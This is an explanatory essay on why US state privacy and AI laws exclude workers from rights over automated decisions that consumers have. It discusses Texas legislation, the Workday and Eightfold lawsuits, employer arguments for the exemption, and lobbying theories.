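# Why legislators exempt workplace AI from rights granted to consumers

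## Consumer rights over automated decisions, and how laws leave workers out

The United States has no general federal law on what companies may do with personal data, but state legislators have filled much of the gap. California passed the first broad privacy statute in 2018, and *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Solove, 2026) reports that nearly half the states had similar ones by 2026. These general laws give residents rights over the data businesses hold about them, and most also give them some say over the decisions that software makes from it. Drafters almost always give these rights to "consumers" and define a consumer as someone acting in private life, which leaves out people at work. A woman who can see, correct and delete the profile a store has built from her purchases usually has no such power over the score the same store's software gives her as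 an employee.

The reasons legislators exclude workers are disputed. The main explanations are that employment needs its own rules, that employers and software vendors lobbied for the exclusion, that drafters copied their definitions from consumer-protection law, and that workers win coverage only where unions are strong. Coverage also changed in 2026, when California, Colorado and Connecticut extended some protections to workers and the European Union postponed some of its own.

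### The rights, and the software at work

A business must publish what data it collects and why (notice), but a consumer has to make a request to use her other rights. She can ask whether a business holds data about her and see it (access), make the business fix errors (correction), make it erase the data (deletion), and take a copy elsewhere (portability). She can also opt out, which means requiring the business to stop selling her data, using it for targeted advertising, or profiling her for important decisions. Profiling means using software to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as her health, finances or reliability. The law firm Mayer Brown's *State Privacy Law Tracker* lists 24 laws, and all but Utah's and Iowa's include an opt-out from profiling.

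An opt-out helps only a person who knows in advance that software will judge her. Few states give rights to someone who has already received an unfavorable decision. Minnesota and Vermont let consumers question the result of profiling, and Solove describes rights in a few states to learn the reason for a decision, review the data behind it, and have the company decide again if the data was wrong. These rights fall short of full human review, in which a person with the power to change the outcome looks at the case afresh. Delaware will let consumers request information about automated decision-making from January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026).

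Most of these laws also lack a private right of action, which would let people sue over violations themselves. Solove finds one only in California, and only for data security failures. Elsewhere, a consumer whom a business ignores has to rely on the state attorney general, who may not act.

Employers use much the same software, which is usually called automated decision-making technology (ADMT) in law and processes personal data to make, or help make, decisions about people. When employers use it to assign, schedule, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers, this is called algorithmic management. In *Texas Drew the Line on AI. Here's How Employers Are Walking It*, Zulli (2026), writing as a lawyer for employers, describes systems that rank résumés, chatbots that hold first interviews, models that score candidates for "culture fit", and scheduling platforms that forecast demand and assign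 shifts to match. In one of Zulli's hypothetical cases, software at a distribution center tracks how fast each worker picks items off the shelves, flags the "efficiency outliers", and generates recommendations to fire them.

Every one of the consumer rights would clearly be useful in that warehouse. A picker could see the log her score is based on, correct the record for hours when her scanner failed, or ask why the software flagged her.

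### How drafters leave workers out

The simplest way for a law to leave workers out is through its definition of "consumer". *New Year, New Data Protection Laws*, by Argento, Gray and Gordon, uses Colorado's privacy act as an example. The act defines a consumer as a resident "acting only in an individual or household context" and excludes people in an employment context, job applicants, and anyone who receives benefits through another person's job. Because the act grants its rights only to consumers, people in those roles get none of them.

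Delaware and Indiana also exclude people at work from their definitions of a consumer, and they separately exempt data that a company processes because someone is its job applicant, employee, agent or contractor, as long as the data is used only within that role. They also exempt emergency contacts and the records a company needs to run family benefits. Both approaches are employment exemptions, but they can lead to different results. The definition depends on the capacity in which a person is acting, whereas the data exemption depends on how the company uses the data and can lapse if the company uses it for something else.

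The size tests in these laws have a similar effect, perhaps by accident. Argento and colleagues note that most of the laws apply to a company only if it handles data on at least 100,000 residents acting as consumers, or 25,000 if it also earns a set share of its revenue from selling data. A firm with a very large workforce but few household customers may therefore be exempt from the law altogether.

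Even a law that covers workers can miss most of what software does to them, because of its influence threshold: how much a system must contribute to a decision before the law applies. In the privacy chapter of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, the opt-out covers only "solely automated" profiling. A company could argue that the right falls away once a person takes part in the evaluation. (A manager who merely signs the final decision is a weaker excuse, because the profiling need only be "in furtherance of" that decision.)

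State Representative Giovanni Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* set a higher threshold for coverage in its first version, HB 1709, which Texas legislators considered in 2025. The bill covered an AI system only if it was a "substantial factor" in a decision, meaning that the decision-maker considered the system's output, the output was likely to alter the outcome, and it was "weighed more heavily than any other factor". If a warehouse chose whom to dismiss based half on a software score and half on a supervisor's rating, the bill would not have applied, because the score weighed no more than the rating. An employer whose score counted for 60 percent could have avoided the bill by reducing that weight to 50 percent.

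Legislators can also narrow the list of decisions that a right covers. The Texas privacy law lets consumers opt out of profiling only for decisions that provide or deny something on a fixed list: lending, housing, insurance, health care, school enrollment, criminal justice, basic necessities and "employment opportunities". Hiring is plainly an employment opportunity, and promotion probably is. Shift patterns, pick-rate targets, cameras over the loading bay and written warnings are much harder to fit under that term, though most algorithmic management consists of such things. HB 1709 used the wider phrase "terms or conditions" of employment, which would naturally include schedules and pay.

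Lastly, legislators can grant a right but delay when it takes effect. California did this for employees, whose exemption expired at the start of 2023, and the European Union has done it with employers' AI duties. Delay is easy to overlook because a law's text reads the same before and after it takes effect.

### One Texan, two profiles

Ana, a hypothetical Texan, shops at a large retailer and works in its warehouse. The Texas privacy law covers any company that does business in the state, processes personal data and is not a small business under the federal definition, including this retailer.

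As a shopper, Ana can make the retailer confirm that it holds data about her and show it to her. That should include the company's conclusions about her as well as her purchases, since personal data means any information linked to an identifiable person. She can correct the data, delete it, and get a portable copy of whatever she supplied herself. She can stop the company from selling the data or using it to target ads at her. She can also opt out of having its software profile her to decide on, say, an insurance offer. The retailer has 45 days to answer a request and may take another 45 if it explains the delay within the first 45. It must answer for free at least twice a year. If it refuses a request, it must give its reasons and tell her how to appeal.

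The law has gaps even for the shopper. If a profile only picks which shoes to show her, she can opt out of it only as advertising, because that choice is not on the list of serious decisions. The law also gives her no right to have a decision explained or reviewed. If a bank runs the store's credit card, the bank is exempt.

The same Texas law gives Ana no rights over her productivity score. She cannot demand to see or correct the pick log, and the company has no 45-day deadline to respond. In the warehouse she is "acting in a commercial or employment context", so she is not a consumer. A separate clause exempts data that the company processes in the course of employing her, which includes the score. Either provision alone would have excluded her. The data exemption also covers agents and independent contractors, so Ana would have no more rights as a contract delivery driver.

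The harder case is when the retailer uses Ana's customer data to make a decision about her job. Suppose it notices from her purchases that she has been buying back braces, and its software marks her down for promotion. The data exemption covers only data "collected and used within the context of that role", and the company collected this data from her as a customer. The statute also lists "employment opportunities" among serious decisions, so Ana would have a respectable argument that she may opt out. The retailer would answer that a promotion decision concerns an employee, and the statute does not clearly settle the point. The "collected and used" wording should also help Ana if the company mined her shift records to sell her things.

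One older Texas protection does apply to warehouse workers. The state's biometric law requires companies to give notice and get consent before capturing a fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan for a commercial purpose, and Zulli warns employers that it can apply when a face-recognition system installed to control entry starts tracking attendance.

### Texas turns to AI

The state's AI legislation used the same definition of "consumer". HB 1709 would have placed duties on developers, the companies that build AI systems, and on deployers, the companies that use them on people. A deployer would have had to take reasonable care against discrimination by its system, assess the system's impact every year, and tell consumers when it might decide something about them. These duties applied to consequential decisions, meaning decisions with a legal or similarly serious effect on a consumer, which the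 bill said included decisions about "employment or an employment opportunity". But the bill's definition of "consumer" excluded anyone in a commercial or employment context.

Fisher Phillips' *Texas Considers Sweeping AI Legislation* nonetheless advised employers that the bill had significant implications for them, including in hiring. That reading is plausible. If "consumer" excluded everyone connected with a job, the entry for employment would have had almost no effect, and courts are reluctant to interpret a statute in a way that makes part of it meaningless. The Texas definition also did not exclude job applicants by name, as Colorado's privacy act does, so an applicant who was not yet anyone's employee might have qualified. Ana, who was already employed, would have had a much weaker case. Another clause exempted companies that built and used their own systems from the impact assessment,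 unless they supplied the system to an unaffiliated firm. A retailer that built warehouse software for its own use would not have had to assess it.

HB 1709 died in committee. Its replacement, HB 149, kept the title and the definition of consumer word for word but dropped most of the rest. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. A Texas Legislature analysis of the bill described the danger as erroneous decisions that "adversely affect consumers". K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) notes that HB 149 removed the proposed requirement for employers to carry out impact assessments. Private companies mainly face a short list of prohibited purposes, including developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class".

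Law firms disagree about whether that ban reaches employers. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA* (the act's usual acronym) argues that the act does not cover employment uses at all, because a consumer is someone acting in a household context. *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation*, by Ackie, Flores and colleagues, calls the law "generally" silent on employment. Duane Morris' *Texas' AI Law Is Now in Effect* (2026) says the ban applies to any "person", including employers.

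Duane Morris is right on the text of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. The discrimination ban binds "a person", and the act applies to anyone who does business in Texas or deploys an AI system there. The ban protects members of a protected class, which the section defines by reference to civil rights law. Greenberg Traurig's conclusion rests on the defined term "consumer", which does not appear in that section. The term appears in the sections on disclosure and complaints, which do exclude workers. Legislators also wrote special treatment for insurers and federally insured banks into the discrimination section, so they could easily have exempted employers there too, but did not.

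The ban does little for Ana. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and the company first gets 60 days to fix the problem. The attorney general must also show that the retailer meant to discriminate, and unequal results alone are not enough. The ban covers only discrimination that other state or federal law already forbids, and Zulli notes that the main federal statutes allow claims over unequal results without proof of intent. The act therefore gives workers no new right, though it adds a second enforcer and penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot fix.

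The act may also give Ana little way to complain. It requires an online portal where "a consumer" may report a violation, and the attorney general can use the act to demand an AI system's documentation only after a complaint made there. Zulli expects employees to use the portal. The act's definition of "consumer" suggests otherwise, though no clause requires the attorney general to reject a worker's complaint. The retailer need not tell Ana that software is scoring her, because the act's disclosure duties apply only to government agencies and health care providers. Her city cannot step in, because the act bars lower levels of government from regulating the same subject, a restriction known as preemption.

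### Where workers are covered

Of the 23 or 24 state consumer privacy laws, only California's applies to people at work. Mayer Brown and the legal blog Byte Back (2026) both count 24, while Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, gives a technology trade association's count of 23. The difference is Florida, whose law mostly concerns companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. The four states that passed laws in 2026, Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont, generally took what Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) calls "a Virginia-style approach", and all four left workers out.

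Laws on AI and on discrimination are less uniform. Mondaq's *New State Labor and Employment Laws Now in Effect* lists a ban on employers' use of discriminatory AI, which is the Illinois law in the table below. Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch* reports that Connecticut enacted new laws on both consumer data and AI. The table shows the laws as of December 2026, including those passed but not yet in force.

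| Law | Does it cover workers? | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| State privacy laws (24, counting Florida's) | 1 does, 23 exempt them | California's applies to employees and applicants |
| Colorado AI law | Yes | Employment decisions |
| Connecticut AI law | Yes | Employment decisions |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Yes | Ban on discriminatory AI |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes | Yearly bias audits of hiring tools |
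| Texas HB 149 | Barely | Ban on intentional discrimination only |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Employment systems, with duties postponed |

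## The view that employment needs different rules

Employers defend the exemption by arguing that working for a company is too different from shopping there for the same rights to suit both. The HR Policy Association (2022), which represents the human resources chiefs of 400 of the largest US employers, told members of Congress considering a national privacy law that consumer privacy rights "are not designed with the workplace in mind." It asked them to exclude employment data from the law.

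### The employers' case

An employer needs a worker's hours and bank details to pay her, her earnings for tax, and often her family's details for health insurance. State or federal law requires it to collect and process much of this data. The association argued that some consumer rights "would do more harm than good" in employment, and named deletion, prescribed forms of disclosure, and opting out of data transfers. If Ana, the warehouse picker, could make the retailer delete her wage records, it could not later prove that it had paid her properly. If she could stop every transfer of her data, the retailer might be unable to use an outside payroll company or enroll her in a health plan.

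Employers' lawyers also worry about how much data the rights would cover. In Proskauer's *Happy “Labor …” More Privacy Rights for Employees* (2022), the firm's lawyers warned California employers, whose exemption was about to lapse, that personal information at work could include emails, the contents of company laptops, handwritten notes and location records from company vehicles. State employment law might require a company to keep records that a worker asked it to delete. A request to correct or delete a performance review, they wrote, "would seem to defy common sense".

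The right to access personal data raises a different worry. A worker under investigation for harassment could request her file and find out who had complained about her. A worker who planned to sue could request every email that mentioned her, and so collect evidence at the company's expense without waiting for discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side hands over relevant material. Because no judge supervises access requests, she could also avoid the limits a judge can place on excessive discovery.

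Finally, the association argued that workers already have legal protection. It cited the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and the Family and Medical Leave Act, which restrict the disclosure of health information, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which regulates background checks. Federal law also forbids discrimination at work. On this view, workers lose little through the exemption because Congress has already written laws that address employment.

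### Which rights fit the workplace

The exemption removes every consumer right at once. To justify that, its defenders need to show that each right causes problems at work that legislators could not fix with an exception to that right.

Deletion is their best example. No sensible law would let a worker erase her tax records or a warning for harassing a colleague. But consumer laws already face this problem, because stores also need to keep invoices and investigate fraud. California is the one state whose privacy law covers workers. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that a business there can probably refuse to delete much of its employees' data. It may keep data for security, for legal compliance, or for uses that a person would expect in a continuing relationship. These exceptions answer the objection that employers need to keep some records, but they leave a current employee with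 little she can delete.

The right to delete is especially valuable to rejected job applicants, since an employer has few good reasons to keep their profiles once any legal retention period ends. The complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026) alleges that Eightfold, whose software scores applicants for employers, keeps applicants' data and can use it to evaluate other people for unrelated jobs.

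The objection to giving workers a right to opt out of data sales mostly fails. The HR Policy Association complained about a right to opt out of "the transfer of personal data", but the consumer right covers sales and targeted advertising, and a retailer that pays a company to process its workers' wages is not selling their data. Broad definitions of a sale could cover some ordinary arrangements, such as an employer getting a discount from a benefits provider in return for letting it reuse workers' data, but workers might well want to stop that reuse.

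The association did not list access among the rights it called harmful, and access to work records was not new in 2022. Proskauer noted that California employment law already let employees see their payroll records, employment agreements and personnel files. The worry about investigations justifies an exception that could let a company withhold the names of witnesses, material from an open inquiry, and advice from its lawyers. The cost of searching years of email is also a fair complaint, and legislators could limit how far a company has to search. Neither problem arises with Ana's pick log, which the retailer already holds in a database under her name.

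The objection that access would help workers sue is much weaker. The same employers tell legislators that workers can rely on discrimination law, but workers need evidence to win a discrimination case. If access gave them some, the existing protections would work better.

Proskauer's objection to correcting performance reviews is right about opinions. If a supervisor wrote that Ana was slow to learn, she should not be able to rewrite the sentence because she disagrees. But whether her scanner was broken for three hours on a Tuesday is a question of fact, and she could lose her job over an error that doesn't help the retailer. Legislators could exempt opinions from the right to correction and keep the right for facts. If software had used a wrong fact to calculate a score, the employer would also have to recalculate it, since correcting the log alone would not change the score.

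The right to opt out of automated decisions fits employment worst, though how badly depends on the decision. In hiring, it would take recruiters more time but is workable. If 2,000 people applied for a job and 5 percent opted out, a recruiter would need a little over eight hours to review those 100 applications at five minutes each. Shift scheduling is harder, because one worker's schedule depends on everyone else's, and a manager would have to schedule anyone who opted out around the shifts that software had assigned to the rest. If Ana opted out of pick-rate scoring, the warehouse would need another way to measure her work.

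Opting out may not help workers much either. Kistler's lawyers say she had no way to refuse Eightfold's evaluation without making her application less competitive. An employee who depends on her manager for next week's hours may be afraid to opt out. For scheduling and monitoring, a right to have a person review the result would probably help her more and cost the employer less.

### What existing law gives a person judged by software

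Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act protects people with disabilities. All three apply to decisions an employer makes with software. They forbid intentional discrimination and also allow claims over disparate impact, where a rule with no discriminatory purpose harms one group more than others and the employer cannot justify it.

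Suppose a screening tool passes 60 of every 100 applicants under 40 and 30 of every 100 older ones. A rejected older applicant may have a strong age discrimination claim, but she cannot see those numbers. These statutes also do not require the employer to tell her that software produced the rejection, show her the score, or correct the data behind it.

The discrimination laws also do not cover errors unrelated to a protected trait. If Ana's broken scanner lowers her score and the retailer fires her for it, she has no claim under these laws. In most of the United States, an employer may fire someone for a mistaken reason, as long as the reason is not illegal.

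These laws also do not require notice of automated scheduling or monitoring. Ana could challenge a schedule that discriminated against her, but the retailer does not have to tell her that software set it. Even Connecticut's new AI law, which requires notice of some automated employment decisions, leaves out scheduling and productivity monitoring, according to a review by the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026).

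Federal agencies have also pulled back from enforcing part of this law. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the discrimination statutes, published guidance on assessing the impact of hiring algorithms and later deleted it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Workers can still bring disparate impact claims themselves, but they have to find the evidence and pay the lawyers.

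The FCRA comes much closer to a data right. Congress passed it in 1970 to regulate companies that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers and employers. Before getting such a report, an employer must notify the applicant in a separate document and get her authorization. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a chance to dispute it. According to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026), the employer must then wait a reasonable time, and send another notice if it still decides against her. The reporting company must disclose its sources to her on request and investigate errors she points out.

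These rights cover promotion, reassignment and retention as well as hiring. But they apply only to reports from a "consumer reporting agency", a business that assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. If the retailer scores Ana using its own software and records, no agency is involved and she gets none of these rights. The question in *Kistler* is whether the act covers a software vendor that scores applicants for employers.

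### Mobley v. Workday

The main test of how discrimination law applies to hiring software is a lawsuit that Derek Mobley filed against Workday in February 2023 in a federal court in Northern California. Workday sells human resources software to more than 11,500 organizations. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools and was rejected each time. One of the disputed tools compares the skills on a résumé with those in a job posting and tells the employer whether the match is strong, good, fair or low.

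Workday argued that it could not be liable because it was not the applicants' employer. According to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, the court let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was an agent of its customers, since the discrimination statutes count an employer's agent as an employer. The July 2024 ruling matters to applicants because a single vendor may screen them for hundreds of companies. However, Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, notes that it covers what Workday's own AI does, not criteria the employer chose. If a hospital set the software to reject anyone without a nursing license, the applicant would have to challenge the hospital over that requirement.

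In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. Workday objected that its customers decide whether to use the AI features. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the court answered that the group was already limited to people whose prospective employer had used those features to evaluate them.

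Workday then argued that the ADEA's ban on disparate impact does not protect job applicants. HR Dive (2026) reports that the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had taken that view, but Lin rejected it on March 6, 2026. The disagreement weakens the claim that existing law is enough. Indiana, in the Seventh Circuit, and Alabama and Florida, in the Eleventh, all exempt workers from their privacy laws, so an older applicant there has neither a state data right nor a federal claim over software that unintentionally screens out older people. Workday asked to take the question straight to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's, but Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that the judge refused in July.

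In late 2025 the plaintiffs also asked to add three more named applicants and claims of sex discrimination, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In June 2026 Lin rejected most of Workday's attempt to dismiss the expanded complaint, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California's civil rights law may protect people who applied for jobs in other states, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She also let one plaintiff argue that the software treats career gaps, which often follow medical leave, as a stand-in for disability.

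No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people suing over age discrimination, and not to allow wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. To belong to the age discrimination group, a person must show that Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" her. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of members. It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

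These are one side's arguments, but they show how poorly discrimination law works without data rights. More than 15,000 people have joined a lawsuit over a score, and most of them may be unable to show that they ever received one. Applicants with a right to notice and access could have asked each employer for their score at the time. Other evidence has also been hard to get. According to Strydom, the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because the data belongs to the employers. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. According to Epstein Becker Green, a magistrate judge held in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege may protect some of Workday's bias tests, though not the underlying facts about how the tools perform.

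The plaintiffs may have caused some of the difficulty themselves. Law360 reports that in January 2026 a judge in the case said the evidence indicated that their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". But even better lawyers could not have told an applicant in 2023 whether software had scored her.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in January 2026, claiming that its scores are consumer reports and that the company has ignored the FCRA. They did not allege discrimination. Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal through web pages that Eightfold hosted. She got no interview, and she says nobody told her about a report or gave her the chance to correct one.

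The plaintiffs use Eightfold's own publications to explain how its "Match Score" works. A language model compares the applicant's experience with the job description. The software then calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the likely next steps in the applicant's career, and her resemblance to people who have done the job well. Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs combines these features to predict success on a scale from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. The plaintiffs say employers typically look only at the highest-ranked candidates.

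The legal definition of a consumer report is broad. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) describes such a report as a communication about someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation, "personal characteristics, or mode of living" that is used as a factor in deciding whether she is eligible for a job. A prediction of how well Kistler would perform seems to fit that easily. It is less clear whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) quotes the company's answer that the FCRA is a lasting solution, "just to a different problem". Eightfold says that it is a software company, that it neither compiles dossiers from outside sources nor sells reports, and that its platform uses data which candidates chose to share or customers provided.

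Much therefore depends on where the data comes from. If Eightfold only processes the file PayPal already holds, its product resembles software PayPal might have written for itself, but if it adds information from elsewhere, it resembles the dossier companies Congress had in mind in 1970. The plaintiffs point to Eightfold's privacy policy, which they say describes collecting professional data from LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the agencies that enforce the act, published guidance that drew a similar distinction, under which a vendor could count as an agency if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the score. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025, but that did not change the statute.

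Eightfold moved the case to the federal court in Northern California and asked the judge to dismiss it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on August 4, 2026, and had not ruled by early September. A court can order a vendor to pay $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation even if the applicant cannot prove a loss, so a class of 10,000 applicants with one willful violation each could win between $1 million and $10 million.

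The HR Policy Association, an employers' group, told Congress in 2022 that the FCRA already protected workers' data, but CHRO Association's *What CHROs Need to Know About the Eightfold AI Lawsuit*, written for HR executives, warns that applying the act to AI screening could expose employers to new liability. Employers may reasonably say that they meant ordinary background checks. In that case, the FCRA does not protect people whom software scores, and employers cannot cite it as a reason to deny those people the rights that consumers have. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle how to regulate these scores. That position is reasonable, but it implies that existing law is not enough.

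### Rights adapted to employment

Worker advocates can accept much of the argument that consumer rights suit employment badly and still reject the exemption, because legislators can adapt those rights. Congress has already done so in the FCRA. Kistler's lawyers, who include the nonprofit Towards Justice, stress that the act has extra rules that apply only to employment. Applicants cannot rewrite a report or have an accurate one deleted on request, but most negative items other than criminal convictions drop out after seven years, and applicants can dispute a report before the employer rejects them. The HR Policy Association praised the FCRA in the same letter in which it objected to "prescribed forms of disclosure," even though the act prescribes one.

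In a press release that Built In quotes, Jenny Yang, a former EEOC chair who represents Kistler, said that employers are rejecting qualified people over assessments "they have never seen and cannot correct". Rights to access and correction would address both complaints, and they fit employment best. Zweifel-Keegan, who works for an association of privacy professionals, finds California's consumer law "a little tricky" to apply to employees but treats the difficulties as questions of interpretation. For example, California's rules let a company scan outgoing email to stop leaks even after an employee has limited the use of her sensitive data, but that exception does not cover scanning for other purposes.

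Adapting consumer rights to the workplace would take work. The FCRA's procedure suits a single background check near the end of hiring. An employer that had to send a report to each of 2,000 applicants and wait for disputes would hire much more slowly. The procedure also suits pick-rate scores poorly, since they may change every hour. A law for warehouses might instead let workers see their logs at any time and require a human review before a dismissal.

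Employers could also defend the exemption as a temporary way to keep consumer rules out of the workplace until legislators write better ones. But the HR Policy Association proposed no such rules in its letter. Apart from Colorado and Connecticut, few of the 23 states that exempt workers from their privacy laws have since given them even a right to know when software helps decide whether they keep their jobs.

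## The view that employers and software vendors won the exemption

Employers say that workers need different rules from shoppers. Their critics suspect that the exemption exists because employers and software companies had lobbyists in the state capitals when legislators wrote these laws, and most workers did not. Companies certainly supplied some of the wording, but the evidence that they are the reason the laws leave workers out is much weaker.

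### Why a few companies can outweigh many workers

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often lose to small ones. A favorable law benefits everyone in a group, including people who did nothing to get it passed. In a large group, one person's help makes no real difference, so a self-interested member leaves the work to others. In a small group, each member's share of the benefit may be big enough to pay for a lobbyist.

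Suppose a bill would let warehouse workers see their productivity scores, and the right is worth $30 a year to each of 200,000 workers, or $6 million in all. Few of them would give up a day's pay to testify for $30. If the bill would cost each of four software vendors $1 million a year, each has good reason to spend $100,000 fighting it. The workers would gain more than the vendors would lose, but Olson's theory predicts that the vendors would win.

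Olson made an exception for large groups that organize for some other reason. Unions gain members and dues by bargaining with employers, and can use them to lobby. He also thought business as a whole was a large, poorly organized group. A single industry could usually win a tax loophole or a tariff, but the US Chamber of Commerce had no more power than the main labor or farm organizations. He treated one very large company with a political interest of its own as a "group of one" that will almost always act on that interest.

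The theory strongly predicts that vendors will get their way on technical definitions that hardly anyone else reads. Its prediction about the employment exemption is weaker, because the exemption benefits every employer in a state and each could leave the lobbying to others. The largest employers are the most likely to pay for that lobbying.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson asked who bears the costs of a policy and who gets the benefits. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of Wilson's book *The Politics of Regulation*, sets out the four combinations. The table applies them to workplace software.

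| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's name for the politics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people | Many people | Majoritarian | A tax-funded public guide to hiring software |
| A few | A few | Interest group | Making vendors liable in place of their largest customers |
| Many people | A few | Client | Exempting large employers from a privacy law |
| A few | Many people | Entrepreneurial | Making vendors show applicants their scores |

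On this view the exemption should pass easily, because the workers who lose by it barely notice. A right for applicants needs what Wilson called an entrepreneur, usually a legislator or campaigner who takes up the cause of unorganized people. A consumer privacy law already needs one, since it imposes costs on companies to benefit millions of consumers. If the bill also covered workers, large employers would join its opponents, and its sponsor might well drop workers to save the rest of it.

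In practice, groups do not always fit neatly into the grid. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter, replaces Wilson's distinction with one between organized and unorganized groups, because politics itself shapes how costs and benefits are distributed. Eight hundred pickers in one unionized warehouse are a concentrated interest, but they would not be if they worked for twenty staffing agencies. DeLong also raises the legal scholar Peter Schuck's question of what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. Job applicants are often in that position because they do not know whether software rejected them.

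The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule" an industry acquires regulation and benefits from it. Industries may seek subsidies, limits on new rivals, rules that weaken substitutes, or fixed prices. On this theory, a large vendor might help write a law on hiring software. If an impact assessment costs $200,000, a vendor with 10,000 customers pays $20 per customer, while a start-up with 20 customers pays $10,000.

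Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He expected higher limits where many farmers owned trucks, where railroads mostly carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete, and where roads were good. All three predictions held for four-wheel trucks, and together these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. The same test would be of little use for the employment exemption, because 23 of the 24 state privacy laws have it, and differences in lobbying between states cannot easily explain a clause that nearly all of them adopted.

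Wilson thought such theories were much too simple, and stressed that officials' ideas matter as well as companies' interests. An essay in ProMarket puts the phrase "as a rule" first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article, because it claims too much. Still, all three theories make the exemption unsurprising, and the question is what companies did.

### Amazon and Virginia's privacy law

In 2021, Virginia became the second state with a broad privacy law, and later states copied much of its approach. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021) reported that Amazon wrote the bill. The bill's sponsor, State Senator David Marsden, confirmed this and said he got the text from Meade Spotts, a lobbyist on contract to Amazon. Marsden had earlier helped pass another bill that Amazon drafted, on delivery robots. Amazon increased its political donations in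 Virginia from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020, more than it gave in any state except California.

Amazon also referred Marsden to Stacey Gray of the Future of Privacy Forum, whom it called a "neutral resource", and Marsden told other legislators to take their questions to her. Amazon had budgeted $100,000 for the forum in 2018, and Marsden says the company disclosed this to him. Gray said the forum operates independently and has more than 200 donors. Leonard Bennett, a lawyer who advises the National Consumer Law Center, said that nobody consulted consumer advocates and that they learned of the bill shortly before it passed.

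Marsden called the law a compromise and pointed out that Virginians had no such rights before. Amazon said it supported the bill because it gave businesses certainty and protected consumers. The company generally prefers a national law to a patchwork of state ones, but in a 2018 internal update about California's bill, it wrote that if regulation became inevitable, it would "seek amendment language to narrow any new requirements".

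Evidence of influence is rarely stronger than this, since the sponsor himself named the author. But Reuters mostly describes benefits to a company that sells to consumers. The law let technology companies build marketing profiles from customers' searches and analyze some smart-speaker recordings without consent, and it barred customers from suing. Reuters reviewed hundreds of internal documents and interviewed more than 70 lobbyists, advocates and officials, but did not mention the employment exemption. Amazon, which plans more than 25,000 jobs at its second headquarters in Virginia, benefits from the exemption as an employer, but that doesn't show that it asked for the exemption.

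The bill's text had other sources. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, traced the bill to one in Washington State that large technology companies also backed. *Virginia Legislature Passes Comprehensive Privacy Law*, on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, likewise found that the two had similar frameworks, with important differences. Sabin's *Virginia's Privacy Bill Could Be the Blueprint* reports Marsden's statement that a group of stakeholders helped draft the bill. Amazon could have given Marsden a definition of "consumer" that someone else wrote for another state.

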